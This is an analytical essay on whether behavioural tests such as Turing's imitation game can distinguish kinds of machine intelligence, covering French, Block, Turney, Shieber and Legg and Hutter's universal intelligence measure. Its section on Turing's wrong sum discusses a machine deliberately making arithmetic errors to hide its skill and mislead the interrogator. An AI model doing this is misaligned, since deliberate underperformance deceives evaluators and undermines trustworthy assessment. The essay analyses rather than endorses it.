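# Can behavioural tests tell different kinds of machine intelligence apart, and what do human-facing tests miss?

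## Turing's imitation game and the meaning of "a kind of intelligence"

A behavioural test of intelligence uses only a system's answers, actions and errors as evidence, not how the system works inside. Many behavioural tests of artificial intelligence also measure human-facing performance, meaning what a system does in exchanges with people or on tasks that people set, understand and judge. These tests may not be able to tell one kind of intelligence from another, or detect an ability that people lack.

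The best-known behavioural test is the Turing test, which the British mathematician Alan Turing called the imitation game. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) considered the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to deserve discussion and replaced it with a question about this parlour game.

### How the game works

Turing's game is first played by three people. A man (A) and a woman (B) sit in a separate room from an interrogator (C), who knows them only as X and Y. C questions them and must then say which is the man and which is the woman. A tries to make C answer wrongly. B tries to help C, and her best strategy is probably to tell the truth. The answers are typed so that C can't judge by voice. Turing then replaces A with a machine and asks whether C will decide wrongly as often as before. The machine is therefore scored against the all-human game, and it does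 well if interrogators misjudge it about as often as they misjudge the man.

Turing probably did not want the machine to pose as a woman, though some commentators conclude that it has to. Later in the paper a man plays B, and in a BBC radio discussion Turing said that the machine has to pretend to be a man. *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, dates the recording to 10 January 1952. In the usual version today, the interrogator questions a person and a machine, the two "witnesses", and must say which is the person.

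Turing expected that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of a correct identification after five minutes of questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* separates this forecast from the test itself, in which the percentage, the time and the number of exchanges are all adjustable. Turing fixed them only for his prediction, so he did not set a pass mark of 30 per cent of interrogators fooled.

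Turing restricted the game to text to separate a person's intellectual capacities from the physical ones. He saw no sense in penalising a machine for failing in beauty competitions, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. The witnesses may brag about their strength, but the interrogator cannot demand a demonstration. Turing thought typed questions could cover almost any field of "human endeavour". The word "human" is important because a person chooses the questions and decides whether the answers sound like a person's. If a machine has an ability that no interrogator thinks to ask about, that ability has no effect on the verdict.

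According to Gonçalves (2025), in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, Turing was content with chess as a first testbed for machine intelligence until critics raised objections in 1949. These critics, above all the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the scientist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, found chess unimpressive because it is bound by rules, and they wanted machines to master language. On this account, Turing based the game on conversation because sceptics regarded language as the hallmark of human thought. That is a good reason to use the game in an argument with those sceptics, but a weaker reason to treat it as a general test of machine intelligence.

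### The sum that comes out wrong

One of Turing's specimen questions is a request to add 34957 to 70764. After a pause of about 30 seconds, the reply is 105621, but the correct answer is 105721.

Turing labels the answerer only "A", so readers have to infer that it is the machine, which is a natural inference because the machine plays A in the game. IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI Why Alan Turing Wanted AI to Make Mistakes* also reads the answer as the machine's, and says Turing is unlikely to have left the slip there by accident. If he did choose the error, he chose it well, since anyone who adds the two numbers column by column and forgets to carry the 1 from the tens to the hundreds gets 105621.

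Whatever he meant by the example, Turing describes the strategy explicitly elsewhere in the paper. He considers the claim that an interrogator could identify a machine by setting it a few arithmetic problems, because of its "deadly accuracy". He answers that a machine programmed for the game would not try to get the sums right, but would make deliberate mistakes to confuse the interrogator. The kind of mistake would matter too, since Turing thought a mechanical fault would probably show up as an unsuitable choice of error. Computers were already better than people at arithmetic in 1950, but a machine that showed its full ability would lose the game.

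Gonçalves objects to portraying Turing as an advocate of trickery. Near the end of the paper, Turing writes that a machine that learns from experience will pick up "human fallibility" naturally, without special coaching, and Gonçalves takes this to be how Turing intended machines to acquire it. He adds that in a 1951 lecture Turing called it a gross form of cheating to arrange a machine's experiences so that it develops into a form fixed in advance. Gonçalves's reading fits the passage on learning better than the passage on arithmetic, where the machine is "programmed for playing the game", and Turing does not reconcile the two passages.

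On either reading, the interrogator cannot tell from a single wrong sum whether the machine is hiding its skill or made a real mistake. Suppose one machine adds perfectly but conceals it, while another has learned to add roughly as people do and sometimes drops a carry. Both give the wrong answer 105621. Psychologists distinguish competence, an underlying ability, from performance, which is how that ability shows on one occasion under given conditions. The machine that conceals its skill has perfect competence at addition but performs poorly.

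### Turing's own objection

Turing saw that the odds in the imitation game might be "weighted too heavily against the machine". If a man had to pass himself off as a machine, his slow, inaccurate arithmetic would give him away at once, but nobody would conclude that he cannot think. Similarly, a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is "very different from what a man does", and fail the game only because of that difference.

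Turing called this objection a very strong one, but he replied in a single sentence that if someone can build a machine that plays the game satisfactorily, "we need not be troubled by this objection."

The reply makes sense only if success in the game is enough to show intelligence but not required for it. In his 2004 introduction to Turing's paper, the philosopher Jack Copeland argues that success cannot be what "thinking" means, because a thinking machine would fail if it stood out in conversation as very different from a person. He describes success as arguably a sufficient condition but not a necessary one, and compares it with breathing: someone who breathes spontaneously is alive, but a person can be alive without breathing spontaneously. These terms are Copeland's, but Turing did say in the 1952 broadcast that he was not trying to define thinking.

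Even the claim that success in the game is sufficient for intelligence may be too strong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a weaker reading, on which success raises the probability that a machine is intelligent. The size of the increase depends on the length of the questioning, the skill of the interrogators and of the human witness, and the number of separate sessions. A forecast stated as a percentage fits this reading fairly well. The weaker reading is also easier to apply to experiments, since a long series of sessions with skilled judges then counts for much more than a single short session with an inattentive one.

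None of this shows what to conclude when a machine fails the test. Critics have called the test chauvinistic because it recognises intelligence only in things that can hold a conversation with us. The encyclopedia entry dismisses the charge as beside the point because Turing claims only that a machine able to converse with us probably has "intelligence of the kind that we possess". This defence of Turing seems right, but it doesn't explain what failure means, and it relies on the phrase "of the kind", which can mean two different things.

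### Profile and mechanism

Two pupils can finish the year with the same total marks even if one earned most of them in mathematics and physics and the other in history and French. They differ in their profile of abilities, meaning what each does well and badly.

A clerk and a pocket calculator can both add 34957 to 70764 and get 105721. The clerk works through the columns from right to left and carries the ones, while the calculator uses electronic circuits. The result is the same, but the mechanism, meaning how each one reaches that result, is different.

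"A different kind of intelligence" can mean either of these, and an argument that switches between the two meanings will go wrong. A profile is a fact about behaviour, so a behavioural test can in principle measure it if the questions cover the relevant abilities. The results must be reported separately, because a total score would make the two pupils look identical.

Mechanism is harder to test for. The philosopher Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes psychologism, the doctrine that whether behaviour counts as intelligent depends on the information processing behind it. On this doctrine, two systems could process information differently yet be exactly alike in everything they do and everything they would have done in other circumstances. If two such systems are possible, no behavioural test could separate them, however long it ran. But systems that work differently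 will often behave differently somewhere, in their speed or in their mistakes. The clerk, for example, sometimes forgets a carry, unlike a working calculator. Behaviour can therefore be evidence about mechanism, and how good the evidence is depends on which behaviour the tester examines.

Turing's paper contains two illustrations of how little the answers may give away. One involves a differential analyser, a calculating machine that works with continuous quantities where a digital computer moves in separate steps. Suppose that the interrogator asks it for the value of π. A digital computer could not predict the analyser's exact reply, but it could choose at random among plausible ones:

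| Reply | Probability |
|---|---|
| 3.12 | 0.05 |
| 3.13 | 0.15 |
| 3.14 | 0.55 |
| 3.15 | 0.19 |
| 3.16 | 0.06 |

The interrogator would then find it very difficult to tell the two machines apart. The nervous system is continuous too, and Turing wanted to show that this difference from a digital computer would not help an interrogator. The same example shows that the game, played under his conditions, is poor at detecting a difference in mechanism.

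The other illustration is a small programme that Turing had set up on the Manchester computer, using only 1,000 units of storage. Given a sixteen-figure number, the machine returned another number within two seconds. Even though the programme was so small, Turing defied anyone to learn enough about it from these replies alone to predict the reply to a number not yet tried.

### Two ways of being wrong about kind

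Someone who relies on a behavioural test can reject an intelligence because it is not human-like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives several imaginary cases: creatures that do not share our way of life, creatures whose languages follow very different conventions of conversation, and a machine that refuses on moral grounds to lie and so is exposed as soon as it is asked whether it is a machine. In each case, the judge would correctly identify the person but would be wrong to conclude that the other player is not intelligent. The cognitive scientist Robert French argued that no machine could pass unless its thinking had human-like foundations.

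The opposite error is to accept a system as human-like when it works differently. An interrogator who mistook the digital computer for a differential analyser would make a small version of this error, about mechanism. One who took the wrong sum for a real mistake would be wrong about the machine's profile as well, by attributing to it a human weakness it may not have.

An interrogator who probes harder for human habits will catch more imitators, but will probably also reject more capable machines that don't behave like humans. Tougher questioning therefore may not reduce both errors.

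These questions now arise mostly about large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks that developers train to predict text and then, usually, to follow instructions. Gonçalves writes that machines can now pass the Turing test using this technology. People wrote most of the text LLMs learned from, so we would expect LLMs to sound human in conversation even if they work quite differently from people. This creates a practical risk of accepting them as human-like on thin evidence. Developers and researchers also compare LLMs on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark that yields a single total has the same defect as the two pupils' total marks.

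Different kinds of evidence address different parts of the problem. Thought experiments can establish only what is possible in principle, such as whether flawless conversation could come from a mechanism that nobody would call intelligent. The success or failure of attempts to define intelligence formally, without reference to people, shows whether a neutral measure is possible. Finding out whether people can tell a machine from a person requires running the game with real interrogators. Comparing errors reveals more than comparing scores, because two systems with equal scores may fail on different items. Experiments that vary a test's format or instructions can distinguish a missing ability from an obstacle created by the test. Researchers who study a model's internal workings have the most direct evidence about mechanism. Experiments on abilities that people lack address how to detect a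 skill that no human judge would recognise, a question Turing's game leaves out. Studies of evaluation can show which abilities developers measure and whether they go on to build those abilities.

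## Thought experiments about what conversation can reveal

Turing granted in passing that a machine might think very differently from a person and lose his game for that reason. Forty years later, French (1990) built an argument on that point in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*. He agreed with Turing that any machine that passed would be intelligent. But he thought that only something that had lived a human life could pass, and that the test was therefore almost useless for studying intelligence in general.

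### The island where only seagulls fly

French imagines a large Nordic island where seagulls are the only flying animals people know of. Two philosophers there try to define flight. They reject moving through the air, because a thrown pebble does that, and staying up, because clouds and balloons do that. Having wings and feathers fails too, because penguins have both and can't fly. So the philosophers give up on a definition and borrow Turing's idea. They will track a seagull and a supposed flying machine on two radar screens and run any experiment they like. If they can never tell which is which, they will certify that the machine flies.

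The philosophers add that failing the test proves nothing. They only want a guarantee that whatever passes can fly, and they get one, since bullets, soap bubbles and snowballs all fail. But helicopters, jets, bats, beetles and hummingbirds also fail, and perhaps even seagulls from elsewhere, so the islanders' test only detects flight as a Nordic seagull does it.

The radar screens serve the same purpose as Turing's typed messages. They hide features that don't matter for flying, such as feathers and a beak, but the bird's path still shows habits that are also irrelevant, such as dipping in flight. French thinks that typed answers similarly carry traces of a human body and a human past.

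Ten years later French (2000), in *Peeking behind the screen*, added a second parable. A committee of sports professors certifies people as strong if they can lift a 5,000-pound rock with their bare hands. Critics suspect that someone might do it by a trick, so the committee raises the weight to 25 tonnes. Everyone now agrees that anyone who lifts the rock is strong, but still nobody can lift it. The critics had focused on whether passing was good enough evidence of strength and overlooked whether anyone could pass.

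### Questions that draw on a human life

The parables show only that a test can have these faults. To show that the Turing test has them, French needed questions that would expose any machine without a human past. He calls a question "subcognitive" if the answer gives evidence about a person's unconscious network of associations. He lets the interrogator poll other people beforehand and assumes that the interrogator, the human witness and the people polled share a culture that the machine also claims to share.

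French's first example uses reaction times. People recognise "butter" as a word faster if they have just seen "bread" than if they have just seen "dog" or a nonsense word. The day before the test, the interrogator measures how quickly the polled group recognises a list of words and non-words. She then gives both witnesses the same list and identifies the one whose times are closer to the group's average as the human. French thought a machine could not fake these times, because the strength of each association depends on experience. For example, we associate breaking eggs with taking a cake out of the oven partly because of the order in which we do them.

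This looks unfair, since reaction times seem to have little to do with thinking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that an organiser could hide response times for the same reason that Turing hid the witnesses' voices.

French therefore offers questions that don't require timing the answers. The interrogator asks for a rating, from 0 to 10, of how plausible "Flugblogs" is as the name of a Kellogg's breakfast cereal, or of big air-filled bags that people wear on their feet to walk on water. Another pair of questions asks for ratings of "Flugly" as the name of a child's teddy bear and as the surname of a glamorous film star. A machine can't look these words up, because French invented them. People judge them by the words they bring to mind. "Flugblogs" suggests "ugly", "blob" and "bog", which makes it a bad name for a cereal. "Flugly" also suggests "ugly", but it suggests "cuddly"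 and the Ugly Duckling too, so it suits the teddy bear. The interrogator asks fifty to a hundred such questions and compares the ratings with the polled averages.

French also suggests tests that use ordinary words, such as rating dry leaves as hiding places, purses as weapons and grand pianos as wheelbarrows. He would give the leaves about 4 out of 10. No definition of dry leaves mentions that children hide in piles of them, but most people think of it as soon as they read the question.

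Some of the questions in French's later paper depend on having a human body. The interrogator can ask both witnesses to press their palms together, fold down the two middle fingers so that the knuckles meet, and then try to part the other fingers one pair at a time. A person finds that the ring fingers won't separate. In another experiment, the witness puts his nose to a mark on the screen and the interrogator flashes letters, some of them in the human eye's blind spot. A machine that reads every letter shows that it isn't human, as Turing's machine would if it added too well.

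French argues that an organiser could not simply ban such questions, and his case depends heavily on this step. If the rules allow only questions like "What is the capital of France?", the test no longer probes intelligence. Any test of general intelligence should include questions about analogies and categories, but the answers to these draw on the same associations as the ratings of "Flugly". He adds that a person born with eyes on his knees would also give unusual answers, for instance about bicycles or long trousers, although nobody thinks eye position affects intelligence.

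French argues convincingly that a wide-ranging conversation will touch on human associations somewhere, but it is less clear that the differences would always be large enough to detect. One contributor to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry thinks "Flugly" a terrible name for a teddy bear, because it resembles a rude word from his college days. A few odd answers like this don't undermine French's test, since he compares whole sets of ratings with an average. The entry's better objection is that very few interrogators would think of asking such things, so a machine that gets through ordinary small talk has not faced the test French describes.

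### Two claims that need separate answers

French predicts that only a being with human experience could pass a rigorous Turing test. He also says the test measures human intelligence, not intelligence in general. Someone could reject the prediction and still accept the claim about what the test measures.

Jacquette (1993), in *Who's Afraid of the Turing Test*, disputes the claim about measurement. He objects that French treats success in the game as necessary for intelligence, when Turing offered it only as sufficient. Jacquette is right about Turing, but this does little to weaken French's argument, because French's island philosophers say that failing their test proves nothing. French's complaint is that a test can be too narrow to be useful even if passing it guarantees intelligence.

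Jacquette also argues that rejecting the test because machines cannot pass it assumes that intelligent machines are possible, an assumption for which French had no evidence. This was a fair point in 1993, but the claim about measurement does not depend on machines. French mentions sparrows, dogs and monkeys, which have different degrees of intelligence, while the test gives only a yes or a no. In the later paper, French accepts that many perfectly intelligent people, such as those from other cultures or with disabilities, would also fail his version.

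Turney (2001), in *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, agreed with French that the test is too human but denied that a machine needs a body to answer his questions. Turney answered a sample of them with a program that only counted words on web pages, using AltaVista, a search engine that then indexed about 350 million pages in English.

The program relies on the fact that words with related meanings tend to appear near each other. To find how strongly coconut shells suggest musical instruments, it counts the pages where the two phrases occur within ten words of each other and divides by the number of pages that mention coconut shells. For "Flugly", which appeared in no dictionary, Turney searched for words beginning with "Flu" near "actress" on pages that also contained "glamorous", near "accountant" on pages that contained "movie", and near "bear" on pages that contained "teddy".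 Within each group of three, the lowest fraction became a rating of 1, the highest became 10, and the third fell in proportion between them.

| Question | Pages with the pairing | Pages searched for it | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Flugly" for a glamorous actress | 1 | 12,216 | 1 |
| "Flugly" for an accountant in a comic film | 4 | 21,682 | 2 |
| "Flugly" for a teddy bear | 421 | 508,833 | 10 |
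| Banana peels as musical instruments | 1 | 2,998 | 1 |
| Radios as musical instruments | 1,253 | 1,006,207 | 4 |
| Coconut shells as musical instruments | 5 | 1,880 | 10 |

The order of the three names matches French's, and the people Turney informally asked agreed with the order of the three instruments. A program guessing at random would have a 1 in 36 chance of getting both orders right. Turney also allowed himself only one attempt per question and fixed the conversion to ratings in advance, so he could not keep adjusting the method to make the answers look human.

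Some details are less impressive. The only page that linked "Flu" with a glamorous actress was about a milk advertising campaign, and the matching word was "Fluid". In a further set of questions about smells, the program gave 10 to newly cut grass and freshly baked bread and 7 to the ocean. It gave 5 to a wet bath towel and a hospital corridor only because it found no evidence either way and 5 was Turney's default. He wrote the search queries by hand and admits that his own associations may have unconsciously guided him. He also never compared the ratings with averages from a large poll, as French's interrogator would.

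French had said that a machine without human experience had virtually no way to learn these associations. Turney found many of them in plain text with a crude method, which puts French's prediction in serious doubt, even though Turney was far from building a machine that could pass the test. LLMs learn from text by much better methods, so the experiments in which they face human interrogators test the prediction more severely.

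Turney's result also affects part of French's claim about what the test measures, though Turney accepts the claim in general. The test still rejects anything whose answers are not human enough, whether or not it is intelligent. But French also held that anything that passes has a human network of unconscious associations. If a program can match human ratings by counting words, then matching them doesn't show that the program has such a network, let alone that it got one by living.

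### Imitation as a goal for research

French was concerned with measuring intelligence, whereas Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford were concerned with the use of the test as a target for building it. In *Turing Test Considered Harmful*, a 1995 conference paper, they argued that artificial intelligence should abandon the goal of passing the test. Human cognition is "not in short supply", they wrote, so it was hard to see what a machine that imitates it would add. They wanted researchers to work towards a general science of cognition by studying more limited abilities, such as vision, analogy and categorisation.

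Turney's program doesn't answer Hayes and Ford's argument, which does not depend on whether a machine could pass the test. If anything, the argument matters more when passing is feasible. A developer who aims to pass has to work on hesitations and deliberate arithmetic mistakes, and has no reason to work on anything a person can't do. Turney himself wrote that he would find it much more exciting to create a machine whose intelligence was not human-like.

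The Loebner Prize, an annual contest for programs that began in 1991, provides some evidence of the harm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people on all sides conceded that entrants designed their programs only to win the minor prize for the year's best competitor, without expecting the same methods to lead to a real pass. However, prominent researchers called the contest an embarrassment, so it is a poor guide to what the field as a whole was doing. The entry also cites Neufeld and Finnestad, who argued in 2020 that the test neither holds back progress nor closes off other lines of research. A thought experiment can't show whether imitation has drawn effort away from other work, because that depends on what researchers did.

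### A machine that looks up its replies

French accepted that whatever passes the test is intelligent. Block disagreed, and imagined a machine that converses perfectly but has "the intelligence of a toaster".

Block improves Turing's idea before he attacks it. Human judges can wrongly reject an intelligent machine or accept a mindless one. His example of the second error is Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA, a program of about two hundred lines that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words. Anyone who typed "My father is afraid of everybody" might get back "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to the program in private. Block therefore removes the judge from the definition. He defines conversational intelligence as the capacity to give a sensible sequence of replies to any sequence of remarks, and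 then describes a machine that has this capacity.

A person can type only a finite number of different things in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long typed conversations is finite. A very large team of programmers goes through them all and keeps those in which one party's contributions are sensible throughout. To keep the replies consistent, the team might write down what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. They store the resulting list in the machine. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the interrogator replies, the machine finds a conversation that begins with those three sentences and types the fourth, and so on until the hour is up.

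An interrogator can't defeat this machine by inventing a word like "Flugblogs", because the list covers every string of letters someone could type. The machine couldn't answer a question about this morning's news, but neither could a person who had been on a desert island for twenty-five years.

Block says that all the intelligence in such a conversation belongs to the programmers. He compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's brilliant games are no evidence that he is brilliant himself. But Block's argument doesn't rest mainly on copying. He adds in a note that the machine would be just as unintelligent if it had come into existence by a cosmic accident, with no programmers, because its internal processing would be just as elementary.

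Block rules out only one mechanism, bare look-up. He does not require an intelligent system to work as we do. If we met Martians who behaved like us but found that their minds worked quite differently, he thinks it would be "crude human chauvinism" to call them unintelligent.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests, against Block, that the machine does process information, however inefficiently, and that this together with its behaviour might earn it some level of intelligence. Block has no full theory of intelligence with which to answer this. He relies on our reaction when we learn how the machine works, which is strong but not a proof. The disagreement hardly matters for testing, because even someone who grants the machine a little intelligence will agree that it is doing something very different from Aunt Bertha, and the conversation does not reveal that difference.

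### How large the table would be

The usual objection to Block's machine is its size. Suppose that in a very short test the interrogator sends only four messages of ten words each, with about 30 sensible choices for each word. The programmers need to choose only one reply to each message, so only the interrogator's 40 words multiply the possibilities. The table therefore needs an entry for each of 30⁴⁰, or about 10⁵⁹, different sequences. The Sun contains roughly 10⁵⁷ atoms, so even storing each entry on a single atom would take about a hundred Suns.

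Block does a similar calculation for a full hour of conversation. He takes an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical twenty-word sentences, supposes quite arbitrarily that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and allows 100 sentences in the hour, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations. He also describes a smaller version that branches like a tree and stores only one reply to each remark. Only the interrogator's 50 sentences then multiply the possibilities, so the number falls to 10⁷⁵⁰ on his assumptions. Drew McDermott's 2014 calculation, as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives about 10²²²⁷⁸ branching points for 50 exchanges. The estimates differ so widely because they rest on different guesses about language, but nobody could build a machine of any of these sizes.

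Block replies that he never needed to build the machine, because he is attacking a definition, and one conceivable exception is enough to refute it. This reply works against someone who says that intelligence simply *is* the capacity to converse sensibly.

The look-up machine argument works less well against someone who treats the test as evidence. According to *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*, Copeland finds a hint of this answer in Turing's 1952 radio discussion, where Turing's remarks suggest that practical limits on storage rule out look-up machines. Daniel Dennett put the objection to Block at a conference in 1978. In his 1985 paper *Can Machines Think?*, Dennett also accepted passing as sufficient for intelligence, and he blamed a lack of imagination for the common view that the test is easy. He proposed counting sensible conversation as intelligence if the system produces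 it without an exponential explosion of search, meaning without the resources it needs multiplying at every step.

Block answers that this amendment concedes his point, because it is a condition on what happens inside the system. He also finds the condition unclear. If the system must avoid the explosion altogether, people may fail, since our own minds may only put the explosion off for long enough to get by. If putting it off is enough, some cleverly compressed version of his machine might meet the condition. The first reply seems right to me only as a point about definitions, because a tester can often learn that the condition holds without looking inside the machine, since anything small enough to exist cannot contain the table.

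Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, turned this thought into a defence of the test. He wanted to reconcile two attitudes that both seemed well founded. Most philosophers hold that passing the test cannot be sufficient for intelligence, because of cases like Block's. Yet if a machine passed a full Turing test, denying that it was intelligent would seem merely stubborn.

In computer science, an interactive proof is a procedure in which a checker tests someone's claim to knowledge or ability by asking unpredictable questions. Someone who is bluffing might answer one question correctly by luck, but would have to be lucky every time to pass. Suppose that a machine has stored good replies to nine in ten of the messages an interrogator might send, and none to the rest. The probability that it has a good reply to one unpredictable message is 0.9, but the probability that it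 has good replies to all of fifty such messages is 0.9⁵⁰, or about half of one per cent. The interrogator can never be certain, but she can make the chance of a mistake as small as she likes by asking more questions.

The rest of the argument depends on a limit on storage. Shieber estimated that even a memory as large as the universe could hold the replies for less than a minute of conversation. A rough reconstruction of the estimate assumes 200 words a minute, five letters a word and one bit of information per letter. A conversation then carries about 17 bits a second, so the number of possible conversations doubles about 17 times a second and reaches roughly 10¹⁸⁴ after 37 seconds. In a summary of the argument, Shieber (2006) says that it replaces logical proof with statistical proof under weak assumptions about what can physically exist. He calls this a very slight weakening that makes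 no conceivable practical difference.

This seems decisive against pure look-up, provided that the interrogator is unpredictable. But many people predictably open with a greeting and go on to the weather, and a machine can get quite far with them using a modest stock of prepared replies. Block suggests combining a small table with tricks like ELIZA's, and points out that the machine would only need to do as well as real people, who get bored, misread questions and change the subject.

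Block describes a second machine that needs no gigantic table. It starts from a complete description of a person's brain cells and computes, moment by moment, what they will do next and so what the person will type. It needs no more apparatus to run for a year than for an hour. Block thinks that it only simulates thinking, but he admits that he has not fully argued for this, and many people who would call the look-up machine mindless will hesitate to say the same of this one. The example still shows that the argument from size rules out only one unintelligent mechanism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes the same gap.

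### From possible machines to real ones

The two thought experiments raise different problems for conversational tests. French's seagulls concern intelligences that the test rejects. Turney's results and Shieber's calculation don't help with this problem, because both concern machines that give human-sounding answers. Block's machine concerns mechanisms that the test can't detect. Longer and less predictable questioning helps with that problem, at least against memorised replies.

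Thought experiments are good for showing that one thing does not follow from another, because one coherent case is enough, however strange. Block's machine shows that sensible conversation does not logically guarantee any particular mechanism. But we can't learn from a single possible case how common such cases are, which is what someone needs to know after watching a real system pass. French's island parable was sound, but his prediction depended on how much of human experience people leave behind in their writing, which he could not learn from a thought experiment.

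Behaviour can still reveal something about mechanism when combined with a few physical facts. A hundred-terabyte disk holds a little under 10¹⁵ bits. If a program on that disk can reply sensibly to any four ten-word messages, it cannot be looking up the replies in a table of 10⁵⁹ entries, so it must be computing most of them. It might use word statistics like Turney's, something closer to human reasoning, or a method that resembles neither. Researchers can investigate which by examining the program's internal workings.

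## Measures designed to be neutral between humans and machines

French's islanders could detect only flight that resembled a seagull's, so they needed a definition of flight that did not mention seagulls. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to define intelligence without mentioning people. They condensed what psychologists' definitions had in common into one sentence: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." This doesn't name any particular ability. Legg and Hutter add that success might come from capacities "some of which humans may not have", and a machine would get no credit for those in Turing's game.

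### A formula for intelligence

Legg and Hutter treat every task as an exchange between an agent and an environment. The environment sends an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. In one of their examples, someone repeatedly tosses two coins and the agent guesses how many heads will come up. The observation is how the coins land, and the agent gets a reward only if it guessed correctly. With fair coins, the agent does best by always guessing one head, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, a good agent will eventually notice and change its guess. The agent doesn't need language, because the reward replaces instructions, as treats do when someone trains a dog.

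They then define the universal intelligence of an agent as

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- π is the agent. Formally it is a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the probability of each possible next action.
- μ is an environment, a similar rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward.
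- E is the set of all environments whose rules a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V is the total reward that agent π can expect to collect in environment μ.
- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ, also known as its Kolmogorov complexity. The program has to run on some particular computer, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine.
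- Σ means that we add up the results for every environment in E, and Υ (upsilon) is the total.

The factor 2 to the power of −K(μ) is a weight that halves with each additional bit in the environment's description. An environment with a one-bit description has a weight of 1/2, and one with a two-bit description has a weight of 1/4.

There are infinitely many environments, so Legg and Hutter could not weight them all equally. They gave simple ones more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. IQ tests already rely on this principle. If a question asks what follows 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, followed by 58. Nobody accepts 58, because the rule behind it is needlessly complicated. Legg and Hutter wanted their measure to reward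 agents, on average, for expecting simple rules.

This choice goes beyond their informal definition, since "a wide range of environments" doesn't imply that simple ones matter more. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to relate intelligence to decision-making in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

The formula gives sensible results for some simple agents. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low, because it excels in one fairly complex environment and fails nearly everywhere else. A crude program that just records which actions have led to rewards scores higher, because it can exploit simple patterns in many environments. Legg and Hutter suspect that humans may not score much higher than some learning algorithms, since much of the brain is specialised for processing information from human senses.

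However, even a perfectly accurate Υ would reveal little about what kind of intelligence a system has. It is a single total, like the two pupils' total marks, so it hides the profile of abilities. It also ignores, by design, how the system works. When critics brought up Block's look-up machine, Legg and Hutter replied that they "simply do not care" whether an agent uses a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table, provided it succeeds.

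Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can find the shortest description of every environment. Legg and Hutter therefore present it as a definition and leave building a practical test to later work.

### Changing the language changes the ranking

The formula doesn't mention people, but it still depends on the reference machine. Suppose, for example, that there are only three environments, and that agent A does very well in the first while agent B does very well in the other two. We can describe the environments in either of two programming languages, which give the descriptions different lengths.

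| Environment | A's reward | B's reward | Length in language 1 | Weight | Length in language 2 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1 bit | 1/2 | 3 bits | 1/8 |
| Second | 0.2 | 0.9 | 2 bits | 1/4 | 2 bits | 1/4 |
| Third | 0.2 | 0.9 | 3 bits | 1/8 | 1 bit | 1/2 |

In language 1, A scores 0.9 × 1/2 + 0.2 × 1/4 + 0.2 × 1/8 = 0.525 and B scores 0.4875, so A ranks as more intelligent. In language 2, A scores 0.2625 and B scores 0.7125, so B ranks as more intelligent, although neither agent's behaviour has changed.

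The choice of language can greatly change the weights in universal intelligence, because the measure uses the length of the shortest description as an exponent. Any general-purpose computer can imitate any other if it first receives a translation program, so the shortest descriptions on two machines can differ by at most the length of the translator. This limit is the standard reason for thinking that the choice of language matters little, and it works for measuring the complexity of a long file, where a hundred bits make no difference. But in universal intelligence, a translator of 100 bits, or about a dozen typed characters, could change a weight by a factor of up to 2¹⁰⁰, roughly 10³⁰.

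Legg and Hutter acknowledged that a different reference machine could change the ranking of agents. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the reference machines being compared were simple. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that the effect is as large as possible in the worst case.

Their proof concerns AIXI, an ideal agent from Hutter's earlier work. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits what it has seen, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it, but by definition no agent has a higher universal intelligence if AIXI and the measure use the same reference machine.

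Suppose AIXI's first action is to press the left of two buttons. Leike and Hutter construct an environment that never rewards an agent that starts with the left button and gives the maximum reward forever to one that starts with the right. They then choose a reference machine that gives this environment a weight of, say, 0.999 and reduces the weight of every other environment to a thousandth of what it was. AIXI now scores at most 0.001, while a program that only presses the right button scores at least 0.999.

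They also proved that for any agent that a computer can run, even one that always does nothing, some reference machine gives it almost the highest possible score. That machine puts most of the weight on an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the favoured policy and stops all rewards as soon as the agent departs from that policy. Leike and Hutter conclude that universal intelligence is "entirely subjective".

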